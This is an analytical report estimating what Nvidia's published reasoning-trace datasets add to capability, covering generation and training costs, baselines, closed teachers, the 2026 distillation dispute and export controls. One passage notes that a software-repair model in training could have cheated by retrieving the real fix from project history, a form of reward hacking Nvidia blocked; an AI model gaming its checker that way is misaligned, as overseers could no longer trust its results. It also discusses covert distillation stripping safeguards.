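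The main RL stage covered mathematics and science. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 72 questions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary open model, checked whether each answer matched a reference answer, and a second check rewarded the model being trained for putting its reasoning in the right place. The run took about 140,000 H100 hours, or roughly ten days on the 576 processors Nvidia used. That is more than 400 times the processor time of the 32B training run above, although the model is only eight times as large.

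The improvement over SFT is clear, at 19 of the 198 questions on GPQA-Diamond. The lead over DeepSeek-R1 is less secure. It is nine questions on GPQA-Diamond, but less than one problem on either AIME exam and 0.4 points on LiveCodeBench, and the finished model trails DeepSeek-R1 on MATH500 and Arena-Hard. Nvidia tracked GPQA-Diamond accuracy throughout the run and chose between saved versions partly by benchmark scores, which may have raised the model's scores on these tests.

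Some of the gain may also have come from the stages after the main one. Nvidia followed it with fewer than 120 steps of RL on following instructions, which it says also helped on reasoning tests, and then 30 steps of RL on human preferences. Nvidia also didn't start RL from its highest-scoring SFT version, so 66.4 may not be the most that SFT could have achieved. The experiment shows that RL took this student past the teacher on one important test, but it doesn't prove that better SFT couldn't have done the same.

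Filtering is another reason to doubt that the bound is strict. SFT on everything a teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher's own habits, including its failures, so the best possible result is a copy. But publishers often filter the data. If the teacher solves a problem in 8 of 32 attempts and the publisher keeps only those 8, the student sees only successes on that problem and could learn to solve it more reliably than the teacher did. That may be how students sometimes slightly outperform their teachers on easy tests. Filtering can't help with problems the teacher never solves, because there is no solution to keep, and those problems matter most when the worry is about new abilities.

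RL can take a student further than imitation can, because the score depends on the answer and not on what a teacher wrote. The student still has to succeed occasionally for RL to work. Someone with the teacher's weights can also apply RL, and starts at the teacher's level instead of having to reach it first.

### Why environments may matter as much as traces

That RL stage required questions, reference answers, a judge and a sensible order, but no traces from DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia had its 49B student attempt each question eight times, discarded those the student got right at least three quarters of the time, and then moved the larger model gradually from easier questions to harder ones. The collection that Nvidia published alongside the models covers the RL stage as well as SFT, and the judge was already public, so an outsider with a good starting model mainly lacks the computing power.

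A later experiment compares the two kinds of material more directly. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia applied RL to a version of the model that had made about three passes over the SFT data, and compared the result with a version that had made about five passes, by which time SFT had stopped helping. Even a fairly short RL run matched or beat the longer SFT in every subject tested. Once a model has learned most of what it can from the traces, tasks with a checker seem to help more than further passes.

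RL may also do less damage than SFT to a model's abilities outside the target subject. *Nemotron 3 Super* says that SFT on long agent tasks often causes such damage and that RL largely avoids it. Nvidia saw severe losses on other tests when it trained on a single environment, so the variety of tasks matters. It used 37 RL datasets at once for Super, and an outsider would find it hard to assemble such a broad collection.

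Checkers are also difficult to build well. When Nvidia trained a software repair specialist for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the model could have cheated by finding the real fix in the project's history. Nvidia permanently deleted all later changes from that history and blocked the commands that could download them again. Anyone who gets an environment with such loopholes already closed avoids this work, a benefit separate from being able to imitate a teacher model.

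Like Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI publishes this material. With *Olmo 3* (2025), it released separate datasets for SFT, preference training and RL, together with its RL software. One dataset is for RL applied directly to the base model. Most research on this kind of RL had used models whose pre-training data was secret, which made it hard to know what the RL itself had contributed.

Environments are less useful to people with small models and small budgets. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites DeepSeek's finding that its small distilled models beat the ones it had tried to train directly with RL. Nvidia's early trials for the Llama models suggested the same, which is why only the 253B model got the reasoning RL. The success with Nano is consistent with this, since Nano had already been through SFT. Training on traces gets a model to solve some of the tasks, and environments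 can then improve it further. A release that contains both is therefore worth more than either part would suggest, and an assessor who counts only the traces will underestimate it.

### The case that data outlives a model

The best argument for treating a data release at least as seriously as a release of weights is that each time a better base model appears, anyone can train it on the same dataset and get a better student. DeepSeek-R1's weights, by contrast, are as capable now as they were in January 2025, and newer models have passed them.

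*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) provides the most direct support. It compared base models of different strength after training them on identical mathematics traces. The stronger models improved in several subjects, including programming and science. The weaker models gained little or got worse, even in mathematics, and tended to write longer answers, as if they had copied only the appearance of reasoning. Traces from a simple arithmetic game called Countdown also improved strong base models in mathematics, programming and science, and could help them more than varied mathematics problems without traces.

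These results also weaken the earlier objection that traces transfer only narrow skills. The student models in *Executable Counterfactuals* had at most 7 billion weights and came from an older model family, and better base models might have coped with the changed tasks. Gao and colleagues found a similar contrast between Qwen2.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B when they measured side effects on programming. So a test with the base models available at release can understate what the data will do with later ones.

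One dataset can also help models of different ages. *CHIMERA* (2026) reports that the same samples improved most scores for a Qwen3 model, the newer and much stronger Qwen3.5-4B, and an older Llama model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. The dataset was new, however, so this is not evidence that old traces stay useful.

Nvidia's own practice comes closer to showing that. Eight months after publishing OpenCodeReasoning, it reported using the material for *Nemotron 3 Nano*. It included DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from OpenCodeReasoning and other sources in the base model's pre-training data. It paired the questions with newer answers for SFT and with unit tests for RL. It also combined them with ideas from mathematics, physics and chemistry to make new problems, which a Qwen3 model solved.

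However, there is good evidence that traces go out of date. *Tmax* reported that agent data from teachers such as DeepSeek-V3.2 made Qwen3.5-9B worse. The fit between traces and student can also change. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), a 7B DeepSeek model gained more from the traces of a 30B Qwen3 model than from those of two much larger teachers, apparently because those traces were closest to its own way of reasoning. The next base model may reason in a different style, so the same traces may suit it less well.

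New models also come with more post-training already done. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) trained the Qwen3-8B base model on programming data from a GPT-OSS teacher. The model improved, but still scored about 11% below the post-trained Qwen3-8B that anyone can download. Some base models have already been trained on older traces. *Learning to Reason* (2025) uses a 12B Nvidia base model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces before post-training began, and a 2024 Mistral model that predates those traces. Training the Nvidia model on the same kind of traces again would presumably add less.

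Released weights can also help train later base models, because anyone who has them can generate new traces for each one. But they would lack the publisher's selection of problems and would have to spend their own computing time generating the answers.

The problems and tests in a data release probably stay useful longer than the traces written for them, because a new teacher can answer an old problem and the same checker can grade a new student's attempt. Nvidia's choices for the later *Nemotron 3 Super* suggest this. It replaced many of the older answers with those of newer teachers, but kept the same competition mathematics problems for RL and continued to use the programming tasks.

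## Estimating what a release adds to what was already available

An assessor estimates what a release adds by comparing it with a baseline, which is what people could do the day before it came out. The baseline includes rival datasets, downloadable finished models, and teacher models that people could run to write similar data themselves. It also differs between users. A company with a rack of processors had different options from a student with one graphics card, even though the same files were public for both.

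### What people had before OpenCodeReasoning

When Nvidia published OpenCodeReasoning in April 2025, DeepSeek-R1, the model that generated its reasoning traces, had been public for more than two months. DeepSeek (2025) released the model's weights on 20 January under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It also released six smaller distilled models and said that customers could train other models on the output of its paid service. Anyone could therefore get traces from DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's permission, either by running the model or by paying DeepSeek to run it.

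Several groups had already published sets of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists sets with 79,000, 220,000 and 894,000 samples, as well as those from Bespoke Labs and OpenThoughts. *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a larger set, which came out in March.

For programming alone, the largest earlier set that Ahmad and colleagues mention is KodCode, with 447,000 samples, so their Nvidia set was about 1.6 times as big. Its questions may also have been better. When Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 answer questions from both sets, the student model trained on the Nvidia questions averaged 27.5 in programming, compared with 23.9 for the one trained on KodCode's.

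For someone who only wants a finished model, the relevant comparison is instead with the best model of the same size that was already public. Ahmad and colleagues report these LiveCodeBench scores.

| Size | Best earlier model | Its score | OpenCodeReasoning student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | OlympicCoder-7B | 40.9 | 51.3 | 10.4 |
| 14B | DeepSeek's distilled 14B model | 51.3 | 59.4 | 8.1 |
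| 32B | QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 61.8 | 0.5 |

The difference at 7B is 29 of the 279 problems. At 32B it is one or two problems, which could easily be chance, especially since Ahmad and colleagues ran the earlier models only once. *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same people, also gives averages over ten runs. In those averages, QwQ-32B drops to 60.2 and DeepSeek-R1 from 65.6 to 61.3, level with Nvidia's 32B student.

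The dataset made a real difference to what a 7B or 14B model could do, but little difference to what people could do if they had the hardware for a 32B model, and still less if they could run DeepSeek-R1. The 32B student had the impressive headline score but the smallest added effect of the three, so looking at it alone would understate what the dataset added at the smaller sizes.

### The cost of writing the traces again

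For people who train models, the alternative to downloading the traces was to generate them. The cost of doing so is roughly

$$C = \frac{N \times L \times p}{k}$$

where *N* is the number of samples wanted, *L* their average length in tokens, *p* the price per token, and *k* the share of responses that survive filtering. OpenCodeReasoning has 736,712 samples. Its filters removed very few responses, so *k* is close to 1. VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* gives the launch price of DeepSeek's own service as $2.19 per million tokens of output.

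The length has to be an assumption, but the maximum of about 16,000 tokens per response puts a ceiling on it.

| Average length | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.7 billion | $8,100 |
| 10,000 | 7.4 billion | $16,100 |
| 16,000 | 11.8 billion | $25,800 |

The middle row could be too low, because *Learning to Reason* reports that a DeepSeek-R1 model averaged about 15,500 tokens on 300,000 mathematics problems from one of Nvidia's later collections. The questions add little to the total, since DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and 500 tokens of question per sample would cost about $200.

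Even the top of this range is small next to the cost of making the teacher. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that pre-training DeepSeek-R1's base model cost about $5.3 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour. Generating the traces again at 10,000 tokens each would cost 0.3% of that. DeepSeek released the teacher in January 2025, so a small company could have paid to generate traces like those Nvidia released that April.

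Mathematics traces cost more to produce because they are longer and the filters are stricter. For OpenMathReasoning, Moshkov and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to generate 4.2 million attempts and kept 2.7 million, so the fraction kept, *k*, was about 0.64. At 15,500 tokens per attempt, all 4.2 million would have cost about $143,000. A funded start-up could still afford that, but most university groups could not.

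Every model that NVIDIA lists as a source of the Llama-Nemotron samples was also open and licensed for commercial use. The same calculation therefore works for that collection, using a separate price for each teacher model.

### What the token price leaves out

The OpenCodeReasoning paper has eight authors, and a month's pay for all eight would surely come to more than $16,100. They merged and checked four public collections of problems. Without the release, somebody else could have done the same, but would have had to repeat that work.

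Removing duplicates and benchmark questions from a dataset is easy to get wrong. OpenCodeReasoning removed only exact duplicates and kept every remaining question. The follow-up dataset was also checked for near-duplicates, and a language model judged possible overlaps with benchmarks, which led to 674 of 34,799 questions being dropped.

Testing programs takes computing power too. CodeContests problems average 193 automatically generated tests each. With 445,618 programs to check, the team limited the tests to 50 to save computing power. Someone who wants only programs that pass also has to pay for the ones that fail. About a third passed, so at 10,000 tokens per response, the price rises from 2.2 cents per sample to about 6.5 cents per passing sample.

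The papers also report experiments that show which choices work. Ahmad and colleagues tried five learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, and trained separate students on correct and incorrect programs. Guha and colleagues trained a student on each of 27 sources of programming questions just to rank the sources. These trials probably took more effort than the final dataset. But anyone can read the results in the papers, so this knowledge would have spread even if Nvidia had kept the data private. An assessor estimating what the dataset adds should not count what people learn from the paper, unless the publisher would otherwise withhold both.

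Published traces also save less as teacher models improve. In the *Learning to Reason* comparison, GPT-OSS-120B used only about 3,500 tokens per response on the same mathematics problems. If that held for programming, generating 736,712 new traces would take 2.6 billion tokens, about a third of the middle estimate.

Nvidia itself has generated new answers even though it already had a finished set of traces for many of the questions. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a later family of its models, for which it took questions from OpenCodeReasoning and other collections and had DeepSeek-R1 write 1.42 million new samples. For a second stage of training, it reused OpenCodeReasoning's questions and had DeepSeek-R1-0528 write 1.39 million samples. The lasting saving for other users may therefore also lie mostly in the questions.

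### A second dataset has a higher baseline

OpenCodeReasoning-II came out in July 2025 with 2.6 million solutions, more than three times as many as the original. DeepSeek-R1 generated all of them, 1.4 million in Python and 1.2 million in C++. QwQ-32B wrote a critique of each solution, with a reasoning trace and a verdict of right or wrong. Nvidia also ran about 60% of the programs against unit tests and published the pass rates, so users can select from those programs by correctness without running them.

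Measured by token price alone, this release was worth much more than the original. At 10,000 tokens each, the solutions would cost about $56,000, not counting the critiques. The effect on ability was smaller, at least in Python, where Nvidia's 32B student went from 61.7 to 62.1 and its 14B student stayed at 59.4. Meanwhile, the Qwen team had released Qwen3-32B, which scored 64.3. Someone who wanted a 32B model for Python contests could do better by downloading that model than by using the dataset.

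The critiques were new, and training on them let a student choose the best of its own ten attempts, which raised the 32B student's score from 61.3 to 67.4. Qwen3-32B, which wasn't trained on Nvidia's critiques, also reached 67.4 when it judged its own attempts.

In C++, the small models again gained the most. The new 7B student scored 51.9, compared with 40.0 for the best earlier 7B model. The new 32B student scored 58.1, below Qwen3-32B's 61.9. An assessor who tested only in Python would have missed the gain for small models, and one who compared the new students only with Nvidia's earlier students would have missed that there was no gain for large models.

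The baseline for the second dataset included the first. The 7B student scored 3.9 points higher in Python than its predecessor, but 14.3 points higher than the best 7B model from before either release. A publisher that compares each release only with the one before it will find a fairly small gain each time, so it is worth also calculating the gain since a fixed earlier date.

### When the teacher is closed

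These cost estimates all assume that anyone can run the teacher and read its traces. That would not have been true if the teacher had been OpenAI's o1, a closed reasoning model from the same period. VentureBeat gives o1's price as $60 per million output tokens, so 7.4 billion tokens would have cost about $442,000, but the buyer would not have received the reasoning because OpenAI doesn't show it by default. Publishing a dataset of o1's traces would therefore have added something that people outside OpenAI could not simply generate.

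Developers of closed models also generally forbid customers from using the output to build competing models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives a recent example. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used data from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to start the supervised fine-tuning of its model Inkling, which it could not have done with GPT or Claude without breaking their terms. Sequoia is an investor with a view on what American companies should do, but the terms do differ in this way.

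Some data from closed models is public. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* page, which describes a dataset for programming agents, lists two earlier datasets with trajectories from Anthropic's Claude models. One has 3,231 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the other has 49,897 from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Together AI generated its own data with an open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and another dataset on its list used the open GLM-4.6. Anyone assessing the Claude trajectories today should compare them with what open models like these can generate, rather than with no agent data.

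A developer can also hide a teacher model's traces after somebody has saved them. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their student model on traces that Google's Gemini showed to users at the time. Google later hid those traces. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, says this was probably for fear of distillation. Nobody can now regenerate the dataset the same way, so the saved copies are harder to replace, although the loss matters less now that open teachers are available.

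Hiding traces protects them only partly, because outsiders can still recover some of the reasoning or learn from the answers. An assessor therefore has to decide whether the baseline includes what people can do by breaking a developer's rules. For a university or an established company, it probably shouldn't. A published dataset adds less for a group that is already willing to deceive the developer, because that group has more options. But a free download still spares it the expense of getting access and the risk of losing that access halfway through.

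### The 2026 dispute over distillation

A public argument over how much such groups gain began in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's output. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 accounts in all. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

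Anthropic says the campaigns focused on agentic reasoning, tool use and programming. It attributes them to the three companies with high confidence, based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so readers can't check the attribution. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the accusations for Fortune and placed them in a long-running debate about where standard industry practice becomes fraud.

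Anthropic says that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without protections. They could spread more widely if the company that distilled the model then releases its weights. Anthropic also says that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. If so, restrictions on exporting chips to China would look less effective than they are.

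On the same day, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, published its *Issue Brief* (2026), which distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Authorised distillation includes distillation within a company and from an open model whose licence permits it. Adversarial distillation usually involves covert access, and often a breach of the developer's terms. The Forum shares Anthropic's worry about lost safeguards, but it also says that authorised distillation has driven much of the innovation in language models, and that the two kinds are hard to tell apart from the requests alone.

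By this definition, Nvidia's datasets generated with DeepSeek, Qwen and other openly licensed models are authorised. Authorisation doesn't mean the samples are safe, because it doesn't affect what a student model learns from them.

Lambert, who also works on the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the alarm was overdone. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he called the effect on DeepSeek's next model negligible. For the other two companies, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which makes 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in the SFT data for Olmo 3. He accepted that that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training and that Anthropic was right to be concerned, but he didn't think distillation was a crucial factor in what the companies achieved.

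One of his reasons is that a strong model's output doesn't automatically improve a student model, and sometimes makes it worse. Another is that RL is becoming more important. Most of the computing power used in RL goes into generating attempts by the model being trained, and a company can't replace those with text from Claude.

Applied to DeepSeek, Lambert's assumption gives 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, at most about half the size of OpenCodeReasoning. That would matter a great deal to a group with no reasoning model, given how much Muennighoff and colleagues gained from a thousand traces. DeepSeek already had strong reasoning models, so "negligible" is plausible in its case. But the amount of text doesn't fully measure the benefit. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers in a way suited to RL, and a grade can be useful even if it is only a few tokens long. Lambert thinks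 DeepSeek was only experimenting with this.

Neither side has measured how much Claude's output improved the accused companies' models. Anthropic's count measures how much text the companies got, and Lambert's estimate converts that count into tokens. A proper test would compare two copies of one model, one trained with Claude's output and one without. Only the accused companies could run this test on their own models.

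Other commentators also expect a modest effect. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that traces from a strong model give a new reasoning model an excellent start, but argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that these laboratories would cope without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback, worst for the independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with their own data. These judgements by people who know the industry agree with the experiments on SFT and RL, but those experiments did not involve Chinese laboratories' largest models.

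In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert also argues that what the three companies did should be called jailbreaking or abuse, because distillation is a standard technique that most of the field relies on. He points out that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open models, and his own team's Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed ones. He also quotes Elon Musk's testimony that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Lambert fears that hasty rules against distillation would mainly hurt academics and small American companies. He has an obvious stake in this, as does Anthropic, which wants to protect Claude.

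If the accusations are true, some of Claude's ability may have reached Nvidia's data indirectly, because Kimi and MiniMax models wrote part of the recent collections and may have learned from Claude. But the weights of those models were already public when Nvidia used them. Their release would have done more to spread that ability, and Nvidia's data would add little to it.

### How the added effect changes as open models improve

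The gap recovered can be turned into an estimate of the added effect by including the best alternative:

$$\text{added effect} = B + R\,(T - B) - A$$

*B* and *T* are the scores of the base model and the teacher, *R* is the gap recovered, and *A* is the score of the best model the same user could already get and run. A negative result means the release adds nothing to the user's ability on that test.

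Suppose a closed teacher scores 80, the base model 40 and the best open model 50, and that training the base model on the teacher's data closes 60% of the gap between them. The resulting student scores 64, so the data adds 14 points to what the best open model already offered. If a new open model scores 65 six months later, that advantage is gone. Training the new model on the old data could still help. If this again closed 60% of the gap to the teacher, the new model would score 74, a gain of 9 points. It would probably gain less, because the easier gains come first and the old traces may suit the new model badly.

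If the teacher is open, *A* is at least as high as *T* for anyone who can run it, so a student that falls short of the teacher adds no ability for them, however much of the gap it recovers. For everyone else, *A* is set by the best model that fits their hardware, and it rises whenever a better small model comes out.

A dataset from a closed model keeps its advantage at most until open models catch up, which can happen quickly. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025 and reported that, in its own tests, the model matched a version of o1 dated 17 December, five weeks earlier. Five weeks may not be typical, because this is one company's claim about one kind of ability, and OpenAI had already announced its first reasoning model in September 2024.

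The lag also depends on the subject. In February 2026, Lambert thought that no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at agent tasks, though he expected its lead to narrow over the next few months. He thought there were plenty of models to distil from in mathematics. At that time, a set of mathematics traces from a closed model would have added little, but a large set of its agent trajectories could have put developers who trained on them months ahead.

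Later in 2026, Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open models were now strong enough to make Claude or GPT unnecessary as teachers. He suggested that open models might even be easier to distil from because people can modify them. If he is right, new datasets from open teachers add steadily less ability, and even data from closed teachers has stronger alternatives.

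However, there are reasons to think the lag will persist. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that many of the most notable innovations, such as the discovery of scaling laws and the first reasoning models, have come from the companies with the most computing power. It also argues that there is no reason to expect laboratories with less computing power to find new methods faster. They can copy an innovation once they know about it, but the best closed model is ahead of every open one until they have copied it.

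A publisher could add much more capability by releasing traces from a model that is better than any open one. Nvidia's releases have added little because it chose open teachers, but a dataset's format doesn't guarantee that its effect will be small. Some of the trajectories behind *Nemotron 3 Ultra* came from an unnamed "strong model", and Nvidia has also trained specialist models that it doesn't list for release. If it published traces from a specialist that was better at web search or software engineering than any open model, users could not generate the same data themselves. The price of the tokens would then be a poor guide to the release's value, and the assessor would need to train a student on the traces and compare it with the best open model in that subject.

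## Working out who can use the data and what it costs them

An assessor needs to know what it costs to train a model on Nvidia's datasets, which groups can afford that, and what those groups lacked before.

### Training the 32B student

A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, counting repeats. Two of the six operations are for making the prediction, two for tracing its error back through the model, and two for calculating how each weight should change.

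Ahmad and colleagues made three passes over OpenCodeReasoning's 736,712 samples. If a sample averages 10,000 tokens, the middle assumption in the earlier estimate of what the traces cost to generate, *D* is about 22.1 billion and

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (22.1 \times 10^9) \approx 4.2 \times 10^{21}$$

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training, but training runs achieve only part of that. At 40% of that rate, the job takes about 3,000 processor-hours, which is two days on 64 processors or just over two weeks on a server with eight.

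Renting an H100 cost an average of $2.80 an hour in March 2026, according to the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. At that price, the 32B student would cost about $8,400 to train.

Partial fine-tuning is cheaper. The most common form leaves each of the model's large tables of weights, *W*, as it is and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it:

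$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the two thin tables contain 160,000 numbers in total. Training no longer has to work out changes to *W*, so it needs about four operations per weight per token instead of six.

| Student | Weights trained | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | All | 3,000 | $8,400 |
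| 32B | Thin tables only | 2,000 | $5,600 |
| 7B | All | 650 | $1,800 |
| 7B | Thin tables only | 430 | $1,200 |

The larger saving is in memory. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight because it stores each weight along with its latest correction and some running averages. The 32B student therefore needs 512 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80. With partial fine-tuning, the frozen weights need only two bytes each, or 64 gigabytes in total, and can be compressed further. However, the thin tables it trains may not learn everything in several hundred thousand samples, so the student could recover less of the gap.

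### Why the real bill is higher

Trace length is the least certain number in this estimate, and the cost rises in proportion to it. *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute's report on its open models, counts 20.9 billion tokens in 3.91 million traces from the Llama-Nemotron set, which works out to about 5,300 tokens each. The mathematics traces measured in *Learning to Reason* averaged 15,500 tokens. Over that range of lengths, the 32B student costs $4,500 to $13,000.

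Published training runs suggest that it is optimistic to assume processors run at 40% of their top speed. The run in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* took 320 H100 hours for one pass over 100,000 samples with a 32B model. Either the traces in that run were longer than 10,000 tokens or the processors ran at less than half the assumed efficiency. Three passes over OpenCodeReasoning would be 22 times as much work, taking about 7,100 hours and costing $20,000.

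The final run is also only part of the work. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a study of RL without answer keys, used about 8,000 processor-hours in total. Repeating its final results would take no more than 1,000, and the rest went on preliminary studies and failed runs. A team that follows Nvidia's published settings can skip some of this work, but it still has to test its models. The Allen Institute used 10 to 20% of its computing budget for testing while developing its 7B model.

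Even a group with enough money can't always rent processors. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that short-term rentals had sold out. A group that wants 64 processors for two days would need a short-term rental. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100 or H200 processors, half the providers it asked had none left. The firm sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it has a financial interest in the subject.

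Even with these additions, training a student is cheap compared with building a reasoning model from nothing, and free traces account for a large part of the saving. Regenerating OpenCodeReasoning's traces would cost about $16,100 at DeepSeek's launch price. Downloading them instead cuts the combined cost of generation and training by about 90% for the 7B student and by about two thirds for the 32B student, or a little under half at the slower speed of the published run. People training small models therefore save the largest share of their costs.

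### Individuals and universities

A hobbyist typically has a gaming graphics card and free access to base models, but is short of memory, time and money. Such a card has enough memory to partially fine-tune a 7B model. If the card runs at a sixth of an H100's speed, training on the full dataset would take three and a half months. Training on a thousand samples would take an evening, but Gao and colleagues found that a set of about that size slightly lowered the average mathematics scores of 7B and 8B models. Most hobbyists would do better to download a student model that somebody else has trained.

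University groups have the skill to train models and usually some hardware. The project behind *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* never used more than one server at a time. Fully training a 7B model on OpenCodeReasoning would have taken about 8% of the project's processor-hours, and a 32B model more than a third. Few such groups could also spare the processors to run DeepSeek-R1 on hundreds of thousands of problems, so the published traces give them data they would struggle to generate themselves.

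Researchers also use the data in experiments on other subjects. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* uses 200,000 Nemotron conversations, about 257 million tokens. One pass over them with a 7B model would take about eight H100 hours, or little more than $20. A shared dataset also lets two groups compare training methods without wondering whether the data caused a difference in results.

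### Companies and national programmes

A company with good engineers may want Nvidia's questions more than its traces. Ji and colleagues at Beike, a Chinese property company, built AM-Thinking-v1 partly from science and instruction-following questions in the Llama-Nemotron set. They combined these with questions from many other public collections and trained on newly generated responses, using 2.84 million samples for SFT and then applying RL. In their own comparison, the finished 32B model slightly outscored Nvidia's 253B model on AIME 2025. They don't say how many of the questions came from Nvidia, so it is unknown how much Nvidia's data contributed.

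A start-up without such a team gets more from the finished traces, because it can train a working student model with one training run and a few weeks of an engineer's time. It still needs something else to sell, because its competitors can download the same traces.

National AI programmes often have public money, processors and text in their own language, but they are less likely to have a strong reasoning model or people experienced in post-training. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that its developers present as sovereign. They added Nvidia's Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1 to its training data to improve reasoning and instruction following. Qwen and DeepSeek models generated much of that dataset, and according to *EngGPT2*, anyone who distributes a model trained on it must comply with the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. Although the developers own their model's weights, these terms limit what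 they can do with them.

Most published traces are in English, which adds to the cost for people who need them in other languages. For *ReasonXL* (2026), researchers translated traces, including some from Nvidia's SFT data for its Nemotron-Cascade models, into four languages so that models could reason in them. The English traces were free, but translating them took about 15,550 hours on Nvidia's newer B200 processors, three quarters of all the computing time reported. At SemiAnalysis's April 2026 price of $3.68 an hour, that is about $57,000, while each SFT run on a 7B model cost around $1,800. The researchers plan to publish their translations, so the next group working in those languages could avoid most of this expense.

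### Large laboratories and chip export controls

A laboratory that already has a strong reasoning model gains little from DeepSeek-R1's old traces because it can generate better ones, as Nvidia did for *Nemotron-Cascade*. A capable laboratory that is short of processors is a harder case. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, partly to slow AI development there, and published traces could weaken that policy if they made up for the shortage of chips.

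Training a student on traces takes too little computing power for export controls to prevent it. *Reasoning with OmniThought* (2025) presents another large set of reasoning traces and describes training a 32B model in about 140 hours on 64 A800 processors. Nvidia designed the A800, which has slower connections between chips, for the Chinese market after the first controls in 2022, and the United States restricted it too a year later. The run took about 9,000 processor-hours, which a company that bought A800s while they were legal could easily supply.

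Traces can also save a laboratory some of the computing power needed for RL. Nvidia's main RL run for its 253B Llama model took about 140,000 H100 hours, 47 times the estimate for training the 32B student. The models differ in size, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the possible saving. If an American company published traces from a closed model that was well ahead of every open one, it would give Chinese laboratories part of what its own chips had produced.

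Nvidia's releases have mostly not done this, because the main teachers were Chinese models with public weights. A Chinese laboratory could already run those models with few processors. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, at two operations per weight. Generating 7.4 billion tokens takes about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations, an eighth of what the student's training requires. Processors are much less efficient at generating text than at training, but even at 10% of top speed it would take only about 1,500 H100 hours.

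Export controls have more effect on pre-training, on large RL runs and on serving a model to millions of people. Traces don't replace the chips needed for pre-training or serving, and they reduce the need for RL only until a laboratory wants its model to surpass the teacher model. An assessor should therefore count the data as a small help to laboratories short of chips, unless it comes from a teacher model they could not have run themselves.

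### Malicious groups

An organised criminal group could afford a few thousand dollars, and a government's hackers could certainly pay for the largest run in the table. Both can download the same base models as everyone else. They might lack skilled engineers, knowledge of a particular weapon or target, or a model that will obey harmful requests, but contest problems don't directly provide any of these.

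The data is more useful to a group that wants to add reasoning to a base model of its choice, such as one that never learned to refuse requests, than to a group that would be content with an already trained student model. The resulting model would need to be tested to find out whether it is dangerous.

The users named in this section all published papers or technical reports about their work. Criminals have no reason to publish such work, so their absence from this literature is not evidence that they don't use the data.

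### What went into Olmo 3 and Motif 3

*Olmo 3* is unusually precise about its sources. The Allen Institute used Nvidia's material in midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training that used 100 billion tokens of selected text. It also used the material in the supervised fine-tuning that taught the model to reason at length.

| Stage | Material from Nvidia | Amount | Share of the stage |
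|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | Questions and answers based on web pages | 5.0 billion tokens | 5.0% |
| Midtraining | Llama-Nemotron traces | 1.25 billion tokens | 1.25% |
| Midtraining | OpenMathReasoning, edited by GPT-4.1 | 0.85 billion tokens | 0.85% |
| SFT, 32B model | Post-training code prompts | 113,777 | 5.0% |

The last row is a count of prompts, so the team may not have kept Nvidia's answers to them. The prompts probably came from the first Nemotron Post-Training collection. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-0528 generated the mathematics, science and programming answers in that collection.

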